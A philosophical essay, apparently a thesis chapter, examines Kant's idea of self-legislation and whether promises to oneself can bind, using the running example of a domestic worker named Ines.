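Some philosophers accept one side of the dilemma. Sharon Street, as O'Shea reports her view, holds that an agent's reasons depend on what she judges to be reasons, limited only by consistency. An employer can't coherently make it a law always to maximise profit and also never to profit from unsafe working conditions, but this view allows him to settle on the first. Rüdiger Bittner goes further in one respect. According to Reath, he concludes that moral demands have no authority over people who are unwilling to comply. Ines's employer could then escape his duty to pay her by not wanting to pay, and she would be right to think that the duty had never really bound him.

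Rawls accepts the other side of the dilemma. His procedure for arriving at principles of justice starts from an idea of persons as free and equal, which the procedure does not produce. This avoids arbitrariness only because some norms exist before anyone legislates. Those who want to keep self-legislation as the source of moral obligation have to show that the dilemma leaves something out.

### Authorship without a choice of content

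Kant distinguished the author of a law from the author of the obligation to obey it. A lawgiver makes a law binding, but need not have decided what it contains. One could therefore say that reason determines the content of the moral law and that each person makes it binding on herself. The content would no longer be arbitrary. But Schaab notes that this still seems paradoxical, because the agent might be free to decide whether the law binds her.

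Reath develops the idea of authorship without this defect. He accepts that legislating ordinarily involves some discretion over what becomes law and creates reasons that people did not have before. He then separates two levels and places the categorical imperative, which nobody chooses, at the higher one. On his reading, Kant derives it from the nature of practical reason, which is the capacity to justify actions. The idea of a complete justification leads to the idea of a principle that anyone could accept as sufficient, which sets the standard for every particular justification. The rational will is a law to itself because this standard comes from its own nature, though Reath adds, "You and I have no say in this".

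Particular moral requirements, such as the duty not to cheat one's workers, are at the lower level. Reath compares the categorical imperative to a constitution, which establishes how to make laws but doesn't contain them. Every rational agent is a member of the assembly and brings maxims to it as legislators bring bills. A maxim that passes the test acquires the status of a law. The constitution limits the assembly, but it also creates the assembly and gives it the power to legislate.

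Reath uses an example to explain how somebody can be both subject to a law and its legislator. A professor sets demanding rules about drafts, paper topics and grading, and tells her students the reasons for them. Some students comply because they believe high grades lead to wealth, and others because they always do what teachers tell them. A few comply because they see that the rules serve educational purposes they share. These students go through the same reasoning that led the professor to adopt the rules, so they stand in nearly the same relation to the rules as she does. He argues that everyone stands in this relation to moral requirements. A requirement that holds regardless of desires and sanctions must get its authority from the reasoning that shows it to be valid, and a person who acts on that reasoning is doing what a legislator would do.

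This is a good account of what it is to obey a rule with understanding. But a professor also makes decisions that her students couldn't work out, though they can see why she is entitled to make them. She may have good reasons to set a deadline in the last week of term but no reason to prefer Thursday to Friday. If she chooses Thursday, the essays are due on Thursday because she chose it. Her students can work out for themselves that a copied essay deserves no credit, so her announcement of that rule matters much less. The duty not to cheat one's workers resembles the rule about copied essays. An employer who has never tested his maxim has the same duty as one who has.

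Reath would point to the discretion agents have. They decide which maxims to test, framing a good one may take imagination, and a moral problem can have more than one acceptable solution. Suppose Ines learns that the employer's teenage son has been taking money from his father's desk. She might tell the father at once, or give the boy a day to own up first. If both maxims pass the test, she may choose between them, and Reath holds that others must accept her choice as justified. This discretion is real, but she has it only among permissible actions, and she does not decide which actions are permissible. Reath also says that nobody can know what the procedure will yield before carrying it out, but the same is true of long division, and choosing which sums to do does not make anyone the author of the rules of arithmetic.

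Reath concedes more than his title suggests, since he denies that legislating moral requirements is what binds people to them. If an act of will could create such an obligation, a person could bind herself to nearly anything and release herself just as easily. He reads Rousseau in the same way. A citizen who asks why he should obey a law won't be satisfied to hear that he voted for it, because he wants to know what made it a good law to vote for. On Reath's account, the reasoning behind a law binds people. He uses the idea of legislation to explain their dignity, since beings who can arrive at the highest principles of their own conduct deserve the respect due to a sovereign. He therefore accepts that a norm comes before the lawmaking, but denies that this norm is foreign to the lawmaker. This answers the worry about submitting to an outside power, but it leaves the lawmaker with almost no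 laws to make.

### Practical identity and the Mafioso

Korsgaard gives the agent a larger role. A creature that can reflect on its inclinations can always ask whether to act on them, and it then needs a reason. On her account, reasons come from a person's *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Ines may value herself as a daughter, a cook and someone who finishes what she starts. She could not do certain things and still be such a person, and Korsgaard thinks that to be obligated is to have to refuse those things or lose oneself.

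Ines could give up any one of these identities, but not all of them, because she would then have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard infers that Ines must also value her nature as a being who acts for reasons, since that nature is what makes her need such identities. This is a second argument for the value of humanity. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that an agent has to unify herself in order to act at all. If a movement results from one impulse beating another, it happens *in* Ines but isn't something she does. To be its author, she must act on a principle that belongs to her as a whole, and Korsgaard argues that only principles fit to be universal laws can unify a person.

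This would give Korsgaard an answer to the paradox. The norm that governs the lawmaking would be part of what it is to act, so it would neither come from outside nor be something the agent happened to choose. She compares acting to building a house. A builder who asks why his house should keep out the rain hasn't understood what he is building. She can also explain why anyone should start legislating, since human beings can't avoid choosing, and even refusing to choose is a choice.

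But people do act on very bad principles. Kleingeld (2023), in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, makes this point in reply to Christoph Hanisch, who had proposed that the categorical imperative makes acting for reasons possible. She notes that Kant calls evil actions *actions*, and that he thought the most reasonable being in the world might have no idea of the moral law and still act for reasons. She thinks theories like Korsgaard's face the same difficulty. Korsgaard's answer is that bad actions are defective actions, as a leaky house is a defective house, and that a bad agent is less unified than a good one. This is plausible about someone who lies to his friends and then can't keep track of his lies, but less so about a disciplined criminal.

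G. A. Cohen described such a criminal in "Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law" (1996), his comment on Korsgaard's lectures. His idealised Mafioso doesn't believe in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping promises just because they are promises. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous that he would much rather avoid, such as a killing, he steels himself to do it, because otherwise he would no longer be the man he takes himself to be. Everything Korsgaard had said about obligation and identity seems true of him, so either he has an obligation to kill or there is more to obligation than she had described.

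Korsgaard holds that a person's endorsement makes a law binding on him, so there is a real sense in which the Mafioso has to follow his code until he makes himself a different law. She considered replying that he only *feels* obliged, but rejected this as too easy. She also holds that he has a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso. Her argument for the value of humanity applies to him as much as to Ines, so valuing his code commits him to valuing his victims.

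Korsgaard's reply is brave, but it depends heavily on that disputed argument. If the argument fails, the Mafioso has an obligation to kill and no deeper obligation against it. Even if it succeeds, the reply implies that he was under a real obligation to shoot his victim, which seems hard to accept. The concession also causes trouble when other people have shaped someone's identity. Suppose the employer tells Ines so often that she is one of the family that she comes to see herself that way, and thinks a member of the family wouldn't ask to be paid for Sundays. On Korsgaard's account, he has given her a real obligation to work Sundays without pay, at least until she thinks further about it. Hill's deferential wife would have obligations of the same kind. Both women surely *feel* obliged, but it seems better to say that they are mistaken.

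O'Shea's objection concerns the identities that morality permits. Korsgaard criticises philosophers who believe in moral facts for simply refusing to continue the search for reasons. She holds that reflection should stop only when it is impossible, unnecessary or incoherent to ask "why?" again. O'Shea replies that it makes perfect sense to ask which practical identity to adopt, and that showing everyone needs some identity does not answer the question. Korsgaard could sort identities into those that the moral law requires, forbids and leaves optional. O'Shea thinks the moral law would then settle some questions with no room for choice (*rigorism*), and everywhere else whatever a person endorsed would be right for her as long as it was consistent (*voluntarism*).

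This is harmless in small matters. O'Shea agrees that someone choosing between two novelists for a train journey needs no better reason than wanting to read one of them. But people also ask whether they are the sort of person they ought to be, and he thinks that moral, social, political, aesthetic and intellectual considerations then count whether or not the person already endorses them. If they counted only when endorsed, much of a person's life would depend on the conditions that formed her preferences. Ines may think of herself chiefly as a loyal employee or as a future restaurant owner, and morality allows both. But if she became loyal because her visa depends on it, she needs some way to criticise that loyalty besides checking whether she still endorses it, because the visa may have produced the endorsement too.

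Onora O'Neill avoids some of these troubles by making reason, rather than the individual, the source of the moral law. Someone who defers to an authority without question has reasons that are only as good as the authority, while someone who follows no principle can't make his thinking intelligible to others. O'Neill concludes that people must reason on principles that everybody could follow. The Mafioso's endorsement of his code would then count for nothing unless everybody could follow the code. O'Shea objects that the argument seems to assume a wish to communicate and cooperate with others. Nearly everyone has such a wish, but O'Neill rejects rival accounts of practical reason because they rest on assumptions that some people might not share, so by her own standard she can't rely on it.

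### Whether Kant held the view at all

The paradox may rest on a misreading. In *Autonomy Without Paradox*, Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) argue that Kant never clearly claims that people give themselves the supreme principle of morality. They call that principle the "Moral Law" and use "moral laws" for particular requirements, such as the duty not to lie. They argue that when Kant speaks of self-legislation, he means only the particular laws, and that nobody enacts even those.

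They support this with Kant's wording. The *Groundwork* passage that introduces the idea says that the will must be *viewed as* giving the law, and a few pages later Kant writes that rational beings must act *as if* they were making laws through their maxims. He uses the noun "autonomy" 25 times in the book but the adjective "self-legislating" only once. When he calls autonomy the supreme principle of morality, he explains that the principle *commands* autonomy, not that it results from autonomy. He doesn't mention self-legislation in the third part of the book, where he finally asks why the Moral Law is binding. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he writes that pure reason gives human beings the law, so the giver and the receiver are not the same.

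On this reading, the Moral Law has the same kind of status as the principle of non-contradiction. Nobody enacted that principle, and it isn't imposed on thinkers from outside. It is basic to thinking, and other judgements depend on it. Kleingeld and Willaschek hold that the Moral Law is basic to practical reason in the same way, so nothing deeper grounds it. The usual choice between a law one gives oneself and a law somebody else imposes therefore leaves out the possibility of a law that nobody enacted.

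Kleingeld and Willaschek argue that the paradox doesn't return for particular laws, which are also supposed to bind unconditionally, because self-legislation at this level is only a thought experiment. The employer is to ask whether he could still will his maxim if adopting it made it a law for everybody. A driver who asks what would happen if everyone parked on this corner isn't issuing a parking regulation. The employer also can't repeal the result, because its force comes from the Moral Law and not from his having done the exercise.

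One sentence of the *Groundwork* fits this reading badly. Kant writes that the fitness of a good will's maxims to be universal laws is the only law that every rational will "imposes on itself", and this law looks like the supreme principle. Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that to impose a law on oneself may just be to acknowledge its authority. That is possible, but it isn't the most natural reading of the words. They claim only that no passage *has* to be read in the usual way and that their reading makes better sense of the whole, and the evidence supports this.

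Alyssa Bernstein (2023) objected that Rawls's lectures had already read Kant as Kleingeld and Willaschek do, so the reading they call standard was not universal. She also thought that they confused questions about the moral law with questions about moral obligation, which would require an account of freedom and moral psychology. Kleingeld replies that a reading can be standard despite one exception in a set of lectures, if most authors assert it and see no need to argue for it. She adds that the paper addressed only whether Kant derives the force of the supreme principle from an act of self-legislation, and that Bernstein doesn't dispute their answer. This seems right as an interpretation of Kant, but the second objection has some force. If the Moral Law has no deeper ground, the paradox disappears, but someone who wonders why she should obey it learns only that reason makes her aware that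 she should. Korsgaard would say that this insists on the law's authority without explaining it.

Another dispute is about Kant's later work, where the principle of autonomy gradually disappears. Kleingeld (2018) attributes this to a change in Kant's political views. In the 1780s he thought a law was just if the people *could* consent to it, so a person who imagined herself legislating was a good model for morality. By the 1790s he wanted citizens to take part in legislation through their representatives, and the analogy with morality no longer worked. Baiasu, in *How Far Do We Self-legislate?* (2023), has reservations about this argument and maintains that even if Kant did abandon the principle, he did not need to. If the principle was only ever a test for maxims, as Kleingeld holds, the paradox does not arise in either case.

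The philosophers in these disputes agree on a surprising amount. Kleingeld points out that Rawls, Reath and Allen Wood, who disagree about whether Kant was a realist, all think the supreme principle arises from the nature of practical reason, and that neither Reath nor Wood thinks anyone literally enacts it.

### Making a law one's own

In an older sense, people can be a law to themselves without enacting any law. Paul says in his letter to the Romans that Gentiles who do by nature what the law requires are a law to themselves, and Kleingeld and Willaschek note that Kant's definition of autonomy echoes the phrase. O'Shea traces the idea from the Stoics through Aquinas to Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before Kant. Wolff held that a reasonable man is a law to himself because he knows through reason what the law of nature requires, and so needs no superior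 to command him. An unreasonable man does right only from hope of reward or fear of punishment. In this tradition, people give themselves a law by understanding why it already holds and living by it for that reason. O'Shea adds that understanding may not be enough, since someone who accepts a law but resents it every day is still in some way estranged from it.

This sense of self-legislation avoids both Anscombe's objection and the paradox, because it requires no superior power and reasons come before the lawmaking. People who believe in moral facts can accept it, and so can Kantians like Reath, since his best students are doing what Wolff recommended. Anscombe could fairly say that it isn't legislation, but giving up the word would change nothing important.

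Wolff's view and Kant's both give a dependent person a valuable way to question the duties others assign her. Suppose the employer tells Ines that a decent housekeeper hands over her passport and doesn't ask about her wages. If he were the source of her duties, his saying so would settle the question. On either view, though, she can ask what reason there is for such a rule. If he would reject the rule were he bound by it, she can conclude that she has no such duty, even if she decides it is prudent to comply. To do this, she needs only the ability to reason. But her judgement may be wrong, and her employer has the same ability to judge what she owes him.

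So an agent cannot choose what morality requires by giving herself the moral law. She can choose among the things morality permits, and she can change what it requires of her by changing her situation, for example by borrowing a book, having a child or promising a friend something. If a promise to oneself is a real promise, her promise to herself to stay with her employer for three years could bind her in the same way.

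## Whether a promise to oneself binds when one can cancel it

If Ines promises a friend a lift to the airport, she has to drive him unless he *releases* her by choosing to cancel the duty. A duty is *waivable* if the person to whom it is owed can cancel it in this way. When Ines promises herself to stay with her employer for three years, she both makes the promise and receives it. She therefore seems able to release herself as soon as staying becomes unpleasant, which is when she most needs the promise. If she can release herself whenever she likes, it is unclear what duty she took on by promising.

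### Hobbes's sovereign and Singer's argument

Thomas Hobbes denied in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is subject to his own laws. Because the sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, Hobbes argued, he is free of it even before he does so: "he is free, that can be free when he will". Hobbes thought that nobody can be bound to himself, for the same reason. On his account the sovereign has too much power over the law to be bound by it, whereas Anscombe objected that people have too little power over themselves to legislate for themselves.

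Marcus Singer turned this into an argument about morality in "On Duties to Oneself" (1959). Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out its three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If A and B are both Ines, a duty to herself would give her a right against herself. She could give up that right and so release herself from the duty, which the last premise rules out. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. His argument doesn't affect duties that merely *concern* oneself. If Ines promises her mother that she will stop smoking, the duty concerns Ines's own lungs, but she wrongs her mother if she lights a cigarette.

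Singer also explained why people talk as if they had such duties. He thought that someone who says she owes herself a holiday means emphatically that she has a right to take one and would be foolish not to. When she "promises herself" something, she is expressing a settled determination to do it. If he is right, Ines has a firm plan but no duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* reports Anita Allen's objection that a moral theory should explain such talk, not discount it. It adds that if the talk is only figurative, it is odd that people mention duties to themselves but never rights against themselves, since Singer thought such a duty implied such a right.

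These objections are mostly about language, and Singer could tolerate them. He would have more trouble with the case of someone who accepts humiliation from her friends to fit in, because this seems morally wrong even if it harms nobody else. But he can agree that she shouldn't do it and deny only that she *owes* it to herself not to, as everyone must if his premises are true.

### Duties that nobody can waive

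Most of Singer's critics deny that every duty comes with a power of release. Daniel Kading pointed out in 1960 that if A promises B to do something after B's death, A still has the duty once B is dead and can no longer release him. This is true but doesn't apply to Ines, who is alive and can release herself at any time.

A more popular reply uses Kant's distinction between juridical and non-juridical duties. A juridical duty concerns outward acts. Ines can demand her wages, sue her employer for them, or tell him to keep them. She can't demand that he pay her out of love, and she can't excuse him from caring about other people, because people matter whatever she says. Duties to care about something for the right reasons are non-juridical, and on this view all duties to oneself are of this kind. Kant also used his division of the will here, with one part binding the other. This division may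 not be necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, since a person can pinch herself without being two people.

Muñoz objects that non-juridical duties are more like moral advice about what to value than like duties, because nobody can enforce them. Even if he is wrong, the reply doesn't help Ines. It could explain why Hill's deferential wife ought to respect herself whether or not she feels like it, but staying three years in one job doesn't matter in itself as a person does. Any duty Ines has to stay exists because she made it, and duties made by promising are the clearest examples of duties that people can waive. Margaret Paton and Alison Hills, who both defend unwaivable duties to oneself, accept that promises to oneself do not bind.

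### Owing it to a later self

In *Duty to Self* (2021), Paul Schofield tries to place the power of release with someone other than the present agent, without adding another person. He says people occupy different *perspectives* at different times, each with its own interests and aims. Baehni's *Review of Schofield (2021)* (2023) illustrates this with Alan, who enjoys smoking and has no symptoms, but who in twenty years will have interests that his smoking has damaged. Alan can already see that from his later perspective he could fairly demand that he stop. Only someone who occupies that perspective can withdraw the demand, so he can't release himself now. Similarly, Ines can foresee that in three years she may want a restaurant and have no savings, and she can't withdraw today a demand she could make from that later perspective.

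Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, raises three difficulties for this account, two of which also appear in Kanygina's *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021). One is a version of Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*, which arises when an act that seems to harm future people also determines which people will exist. Suppose Schaab can either work on a paper or play video games. If he plays, he will miss a deadline and regret it. If he works, he will get tired of the paper and stop caring about the deadline. The regretful perspective will exist only if he plays, so he could not have served its interests better by acting differently. Ines could be in the same position. If she leaves the restaurant, she may always regret it, but if she stays, she may be sick of kitchens by the third year.

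The account also seems to forbid sensible trade-offs. In Kanygina's example, an operation would cause 100 units of pain now and prevent 600 units of chronic pain later, 60 in each of ten later perspectives. Someone who adds up the pain will have the operation. But if each perspective has its own complaint, as separate people do, the present one has the largest, and the ten smaller complaints can't be combined to outweigh it. Schofield answers that he has not said how demanding duties across time are. Schaab replies that Schofield must then make them far less demanding than duties to other people and explain why, since he presents the two as analogous.

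The remaining difficulty is that Ines can release herself only from a perspective she reaches after the three years are over. She may then be glad that she left early, but her approval comes too late to have made leaving permissible. Schofield himself says that knowing a homeowner would have let you in doesn't license you to walk in. Singer thought that a dead promisee keeps the power of release in principle, and could use it if he rose from the grave. Schaab argues that Schofield can't say this about Ines's later self, because Schofield thinks the duty would no longer bind Ines if she could take up both perspectives at once. On his view, it binds her only because the release can never work. This brings him close to saying that duties to oneself can't be waived, which is the view he meant to improve on.

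On this account, Ines's promise also adds little to her obligation to stay. If her later self could fairly demand that she stay, it could do so even if Ines had promised nothing. If the demand is fair *because* Ines promised her later self, then she made a promise to somebody who can't accept, refuse or cancel it for three years.

### Bound until released

G. A. Cohen rejected Hobbes's inference that someone who can free himself is already free. In his comment on Korsgaard, Cohen wrote that a law he has the authority to make binds him until he repeals it. He thought that someone who could repeal the law at will is still subject to it in the meantime, though he can't complain that it makes him unfree. Connie Rosati made the same point about promises in "The Importance of Self-Promises" (2011). If Ines promises a friend a lift, he can release her from the promise whenever he likes, but nobody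 infers from this that she never had to drive him.

Muñoz tests Hobbes's dictum in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, the dictum becomes

◊◊p → ◊p

which says that whatever one may make permissible is permissible already. Suppose Ines's neighbour Carol owns a bicycle and would lend it if asked. Ines may ask for it, and once Carol has agreed, Ines may ride it. It doesn't follow that she may take it now. So permission can lead from a situation in which she hasn't asked to one in which she has, and from there to one in which she rides, without leading directly from the beginning to the end. The dictum is therefore not a truth of logic, and there is no contradiction in a duty that a person could release herself from but hasn't.

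Cohen's point doesn't settle how people release themselves. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, in *Wronging Oneself*, think that people have the same basic rights against themselves as against anyone else, and that deciding to do something to oneself is normally a way of consenting to it. If Ines pinches a stranger's arm, she violates his right unless he has consented. On this view, she violates no right when she pinches her own arm because she consents by deciding to do it. The theory is simple and explains why people don't wrong themselves whenever they spend their own money or read their own letters.

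But Ines's promise would then be very easy to escape. Muñoz has called rights against oneself *finkish*, a word philosophers use for things like an imaginary fragile glass that can never be broken because it turns to stone whenever something is about to hit it. If Ines's decision to leave counts as her consent to leaving, it cancels her promise just when she would otherwise have broken it. She could walk out on the second day without breaking her promise.

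### The detainee with the keys

Schofield compares someone who can waive a duty to herself with a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. The detainee is handcuffed, but her situation is very different from that of someone whose guard has the keys. As Schaab understands the challenge, a duty binds someone only if it gives her a reason to do what it requires, and a duty she can cancel seems to give her a reason only to either do what it requires or cancel it.

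Muñoz accepts this and denies that it matters. A sovereign who has forbidden littering may have a reason not to break the law, but he can satisfy it by repealing the law before he drops his sandwich wrapper. Muñoz argues that some ordinary duties to other people work the same way. Suppose he has promised you a lift from the airport and knows that you would gladly let him off if he phoned. He owes you the lift, but he thinks the promise gives him no reason to drive, only a reason not to leave you standing there without having phoned. He supports this with a condition he calls *Stability*, that the force of a reason to do an act can't depend on whether the agent does it. Otherwise the reason would have force only for people who were going to do the act anyway, and could never persuade anyone who was undecided.

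Schaab accepts the condition for the sake of argument but argues that the promised lift meets it. If Muñoz stays in bed and never phones, he still owes you the lift, and he has broken his promise. The duty disappears only if he asks you to release him and you do, so its force depends on whether he seeks release, not on whether he drives. Schaab is right about how the condition applies. Muñoz could still say that the promise doesn't help him choose between driving and phoning, since neither would break it. But it does give him a reason not to stay in bed without phoning, which is the kind of failure promises are mainly meant to prevent.

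With a friend, phoning to cancel is clearly different from failing to turn up. Whether Ines's promise to herself can bind her depends on whether she can likewise tell cancelling it from breaking it. If deciding to leave is the same as cancelling the promise, it gives her no reason against anything she could decide to do.

Schaab thinks such a duty would also be useless for judging people. He imagines Francis, who takes a knife to his best painting because his brother has ridiculed it, and later blames himself. It makes little sense to blame someone for an act while accepting that he had sufficient reason to do it. If Francis owed it to himself to keep the painting, but released himself from that duty by picking up the knife, he has nothing to blame himself for.

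Muñoz suggests that duties that give no reasons can also be used to defend a choice against other people. In his example, Amanda could save a stranger by letting something crush her arm. She may refuse, he says, by citing her right against harming herself, since it is her body and she is unwilling. Ines might similarly tell the support agency that she can't leave because she promised herself three years. Schaab objects that this defence is circular, because Amanda has the right only as long as she is unwilling to give it up, so it can't justify her unwillingness. On the finkish view, the agency likewise learns from Ines's answer only that she has not decided to leave, which it already knew. Muñoz replies that a person defending a choice has to show only that it was good enough, not that it was best, and that circularity does no harm there. But it is hard to see why it wouldn't, because if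 refusing to waive the right is the same choice as refusing to help, citing the right can't show that the choice was good enough either.

### Release that can fail

Kanygina responds by making release harder. She argues that releasing someone from a promise is like consenting, since both make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. If a drunk or confused man tells Ines to forget the money she owes him, she still owes it. Consent has its power partly because people value autonomy, so a release that isn't autonomous lacks what gives releases their effect. On her account, an autonomous release requires *reflective endorsement*, which means roughly that the agent stands by the desire she is acting on when she considers it in light of her deeper aims and commitments.

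She illustrates this with two people who inject themselves with the same experimental drug. Bob, an insecure medical student, does it out of bravado to impress senior colleagues, although he knows they will think it reckless. It gives him severe and lasting migraines. Saloni leads the project and has one test left before a possible breakthrough. She knows the risks and decides the result is worth them. If people have a duty not to harm themselves gratuitously, Saloni has released herself from it, while Bob has violated it.

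This seems to imply that nobody is to blame for breaking a duty to herself, because every breach is a failure of autonomy. Kanygina answers that people don't usually excuse such failures. A weak-willed adulterer is still to blame for cheating, and so is someone who negligently forgets an important promise to a friend. When Linda, who has diabetes, tells herself that a piece or two of cake can't hurt, her later guilt seems appropriate. Kanygina also denies that autonomy is always enough for a valid release. She doubts that a person may accept permanent mental impairment to save someone else's finger, however carefully he has thought about it.

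Kanygina's requirement could have a bad consequence for people with few options. Among the conditions that philosophers place on autonomy, she lists freedom from coercion and a sufficient range of meaningful options. If Ines has too few options to be autonomous, she can never validly release herself, and the visa rule that keeps her in the job would also keep her bound by her promise to stay in it. But the same standard presumably applies to making promises, in which case she was never bound. Kanygina's example of an artist suggests a less demanding standard. He has committed himself to his career and still dreams of it, but the external pressure is more than he can bear, and Kanygina says that he may justifiably release himself. On this standard, he can release himself while under pressure, as long as he endorses giving up, on reflection, as the thing to do in those circumstances.

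Schaab makes release difficult in another way. In his view, people owe some duties to themselves as occupants of a practical identity, such as philosopher or athlete, and only the occupant of that identity can cancel them. A philosopher who owes it to himself to write a paper can't cancel that duty just because he wants to play video games, since he has that desire as a gamer. If Ines made her promise as a future restaurant owner, she could cancel it because she discovered that she can save enough in two years, but not because she wants a free weekend.

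Schaab defends this with a series of cases, beginning with one Schofield accepts. A man wants to play video games, but in two months he will wish he had worked, and he can't get his later self to release him from his duty to work. In the second case, the later self can travel back in time and release him. The duty is no less binding, because friends can also meet and release each other. It also doesn't matter if the later self stays in his own time and sends the release by telepathy. In the final case, the man occupies both perspectives at once, one as a gamer and one as a philosopher. Schaab argues that this changes nothing either, as long as the release still has to come from the right perspective.

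The argument depends mostly on that last step. Schofield thinks that once a single will has access to both perspectives, the person can release herself. Schaab can answer that she can do so from only one of those perspectives, and that even then she is bound until she does. This is convincing about someone whose projects have fairly definite aims. Kanygina objects that most people try to fit their interests together and are less divided than Schaab supposes. She also asks what entitles the man, as a philosopher, to make demands on himself as a gamer. If the answer is that he once committed himself to philosophy, the account covers only duties that come from commitments. That is a serious gap in a general theory of duties to oneself, but it doesn't affect Ines's case, because her promise is a commitment. A monk who has devoted his whole life to one thing is a harder case, because he has no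 second practical perspective from which to make demands on himself. Baehni uses this example against Schofield, and Schaab's account would seem to have the same problem.

Kanygina's test suits Ines better because it doesn't require anyone to decide which of her identities is speaking. Under either account, though, she would have a promise that she is able to break.

### Promises and resolutions

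A defender of Singer can still say that Ines has merely made a *resolution*, an intention formed to resist an expected temptation. Breaking a resolution may be weak or irrational, but it wrongs nobody. A self-promise, however, is supposed to create something that the agent owes herself. Rosati describes a person who makes one as staking her authority over herself, much like someone who swears on her honour. If Ines breaks a self-promise, she fails to respect her own power to decide what she will do.

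Sun's *The Normative Power of Resolutions* narrows the difference by arguing that resolutions also give people new reasons. It begins with a gambler from Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*, who resolves to stop and then finds at the gaming table that his resolution doesn't restrain him. By then he sincerely thinks he ought to play, so he isn't acting against his judgement. Temptation often works like this. Someone who prefers $50 in a month to $30 in a week may come to want the $30 more just before she can have it.

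Michael Bratman argues that the problem with giving in to temptation is that people who can't keep to their intentions can't carry out long projects. Sun replies that one evening of gambling needn't ruin any project, so this doesn't explain why it is irrational for someone who resolved not to gamble to play that evening. She thinks it is irrational because his resolution is an extra reason not to play, and he ignores it. Similarly, a friend doing yoga at six in the morning can sensibly explain that she told herself last night that she would. She remembers the resolution, though her other reasons may mean nothing to her at that hour.

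Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create reasons like this. John Broome asks how a person could give herself a reason "out of nothing". Suppose Ines has no reason for or against taking the river path home, and she decides to take it. If deciding gives her a reason, the balance now favours the path and she *ought* to take it, which is hard to believe. It would be worse if she could make a foolish plan sensible by resolving to carry it out. Philosophers call this the *bootstrapping* problem. Ruth Chang avoids it by holding that people can create reasons only where their other reasons have run out or can't be compared. Richard Holton holds that it is rational to act on a resolution as long as one doesn't reopen the question. Another possible view is that rationality requires only that people either take the means to their ends or give up the ends. Ines could then satisfy the requirement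 by giving up the restaurant, and her resolution would give her no reason to keep it.

Sun answers that promises also create reasons by an act of will, and nobody objects that this is bootstrapping. A promise to meet a plane lapses if the airline cancels the flight, and a resolution can lapse in the same way. Sun allows that someone who resolves to watch television, despite having much better reason to finish a manuscript, gains a reason to watch, but one too weak to make watching rational.

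The comparison with promises to other people overlooks their reliance. The reason to keep a promise to meet a friend at the airport comes from the friend relying on it and not booking a taxi. Sun replies in effect that people rely on themselves too. Someone who resolves to write tonight leaves less time for writing tomorrow. Ines might turn down a job in another city and pay for a cookery course that starts in her third year, and she would then have a good deal to lose by giving up. But these reasons come from choices she made in reliance on her promise, and on the first evening she hasn't made any. Her promise probably gives her a slight reason at the start and a stronger one as she arranges her life around it.

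This makes her legislative authority real but modest, and it belongs to her alone. Her employer can't hold her to the three years by reminding her that she promised herself, since she promised him nothing. People who want others to hold them to a decision have to make a further arrangement, such as a written directive.

### Two ways of changing her mind

Suppose that one day in her fourteenth month, Ines works from six in the morning until her employer's guests leave at midnight. She thinks that she can't do this for almost two more years and will leave tomorrow. Nothing has happened that she didn't expect when she made the promise, and on most mornings she would regret having left.

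Now suppose instead that she spends several Sundays on the question. She works out that after three years she will have a third of the money she needs. A cousin who runs a café tells her what the rent and the fridges cost. She still likes the idea of a restaurant, but she decides it isn't worth two more years in this house.

If rights against oneself are finkish, Ines's midnight decision and her Sunday decision both release her, and the promise was no use to her on the evening she made it for. On Kanygina's account, only the Sunday decision releases her, because at midnight she is acting on exhaustion that she wouldn't stand by, as Bob acted on bravado. Schaab would say that Ines can't speak for the future restaurant owner by citing her wish for sleep, but can by citing the price of fridges. Sun suggests not reconsidering a resolution because of the circumstances one made it to withstand.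 This rule of thumb leads to the same result, because Ines knew there would be nights like this when she made the promise but didn't know about the rent.

New information makes the Sunday decision easy to accept. Schaab gives the case of someone who promises himself to save for a laptop and then gets a rise that lets him buy it at once. But suppose Ines learns nothing new and finds, after long thought, that she no longer cares enough about the restaurant. Someone might accuse her of being fickle if she had only made a resolution. But if she made a promise, she is also the promisee, and a promisee can release someone without new evidence. Kanygina stresses that a release can be valid even if it serves none of the releaser's interests. So treating Ines's commitment as a promise gives her more freedom on a calm Sunday than treating it as a resolution might. Schaab has to add that a duty to a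 practical identity lapses when the person has thoughtfully given up that identity, because otherwise Ines would have to stay for the sake of an identity she no longer wants.

Some of what Ines thinks at midnight still counts. If her employer hit her that evening, her promise no longer applies, just as a promise to meet someone's plane no longer applies if the flight is cancelled. She can leave at once, without waiting until she feels rested. And if she ends most weeks in tears, she should take that into account when she assesses the job on Sunday, when she may be inclined to forget it.

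Suppose, finally, that she packs her bag and leaves on that ordinary midnight, and a month later decides after careful thought that she was right to go. Her approval does not release her retroactively, so she did break her promise. But she had made it only to herself, and she may well forgive herself for breaking it.

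## How well an agent knows its own interests

Ines's promise to herself gives her at most a modest reason to stay with her employer, so whether she should stay depends largely on whether staying is good for her. She says it is, but the agency's staff, who have watched many domestic workers stay or leave, think she is wrong.

### Mill's two arguments

Mill thought people usually judge such questions better than anyone who might overrule them. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, he argued that each person cares most about his own well-being, and that others care very little by comparison unless they are strongly attached to him. He also argued that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When society overrules someone about his own life, it has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit him. The agency's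 staff know how things usually turn out for live-in workers, but Ines knows how tired she is by Thursday, what her mother's medicine costs, and whether her employer is likely to calm down after an argument.

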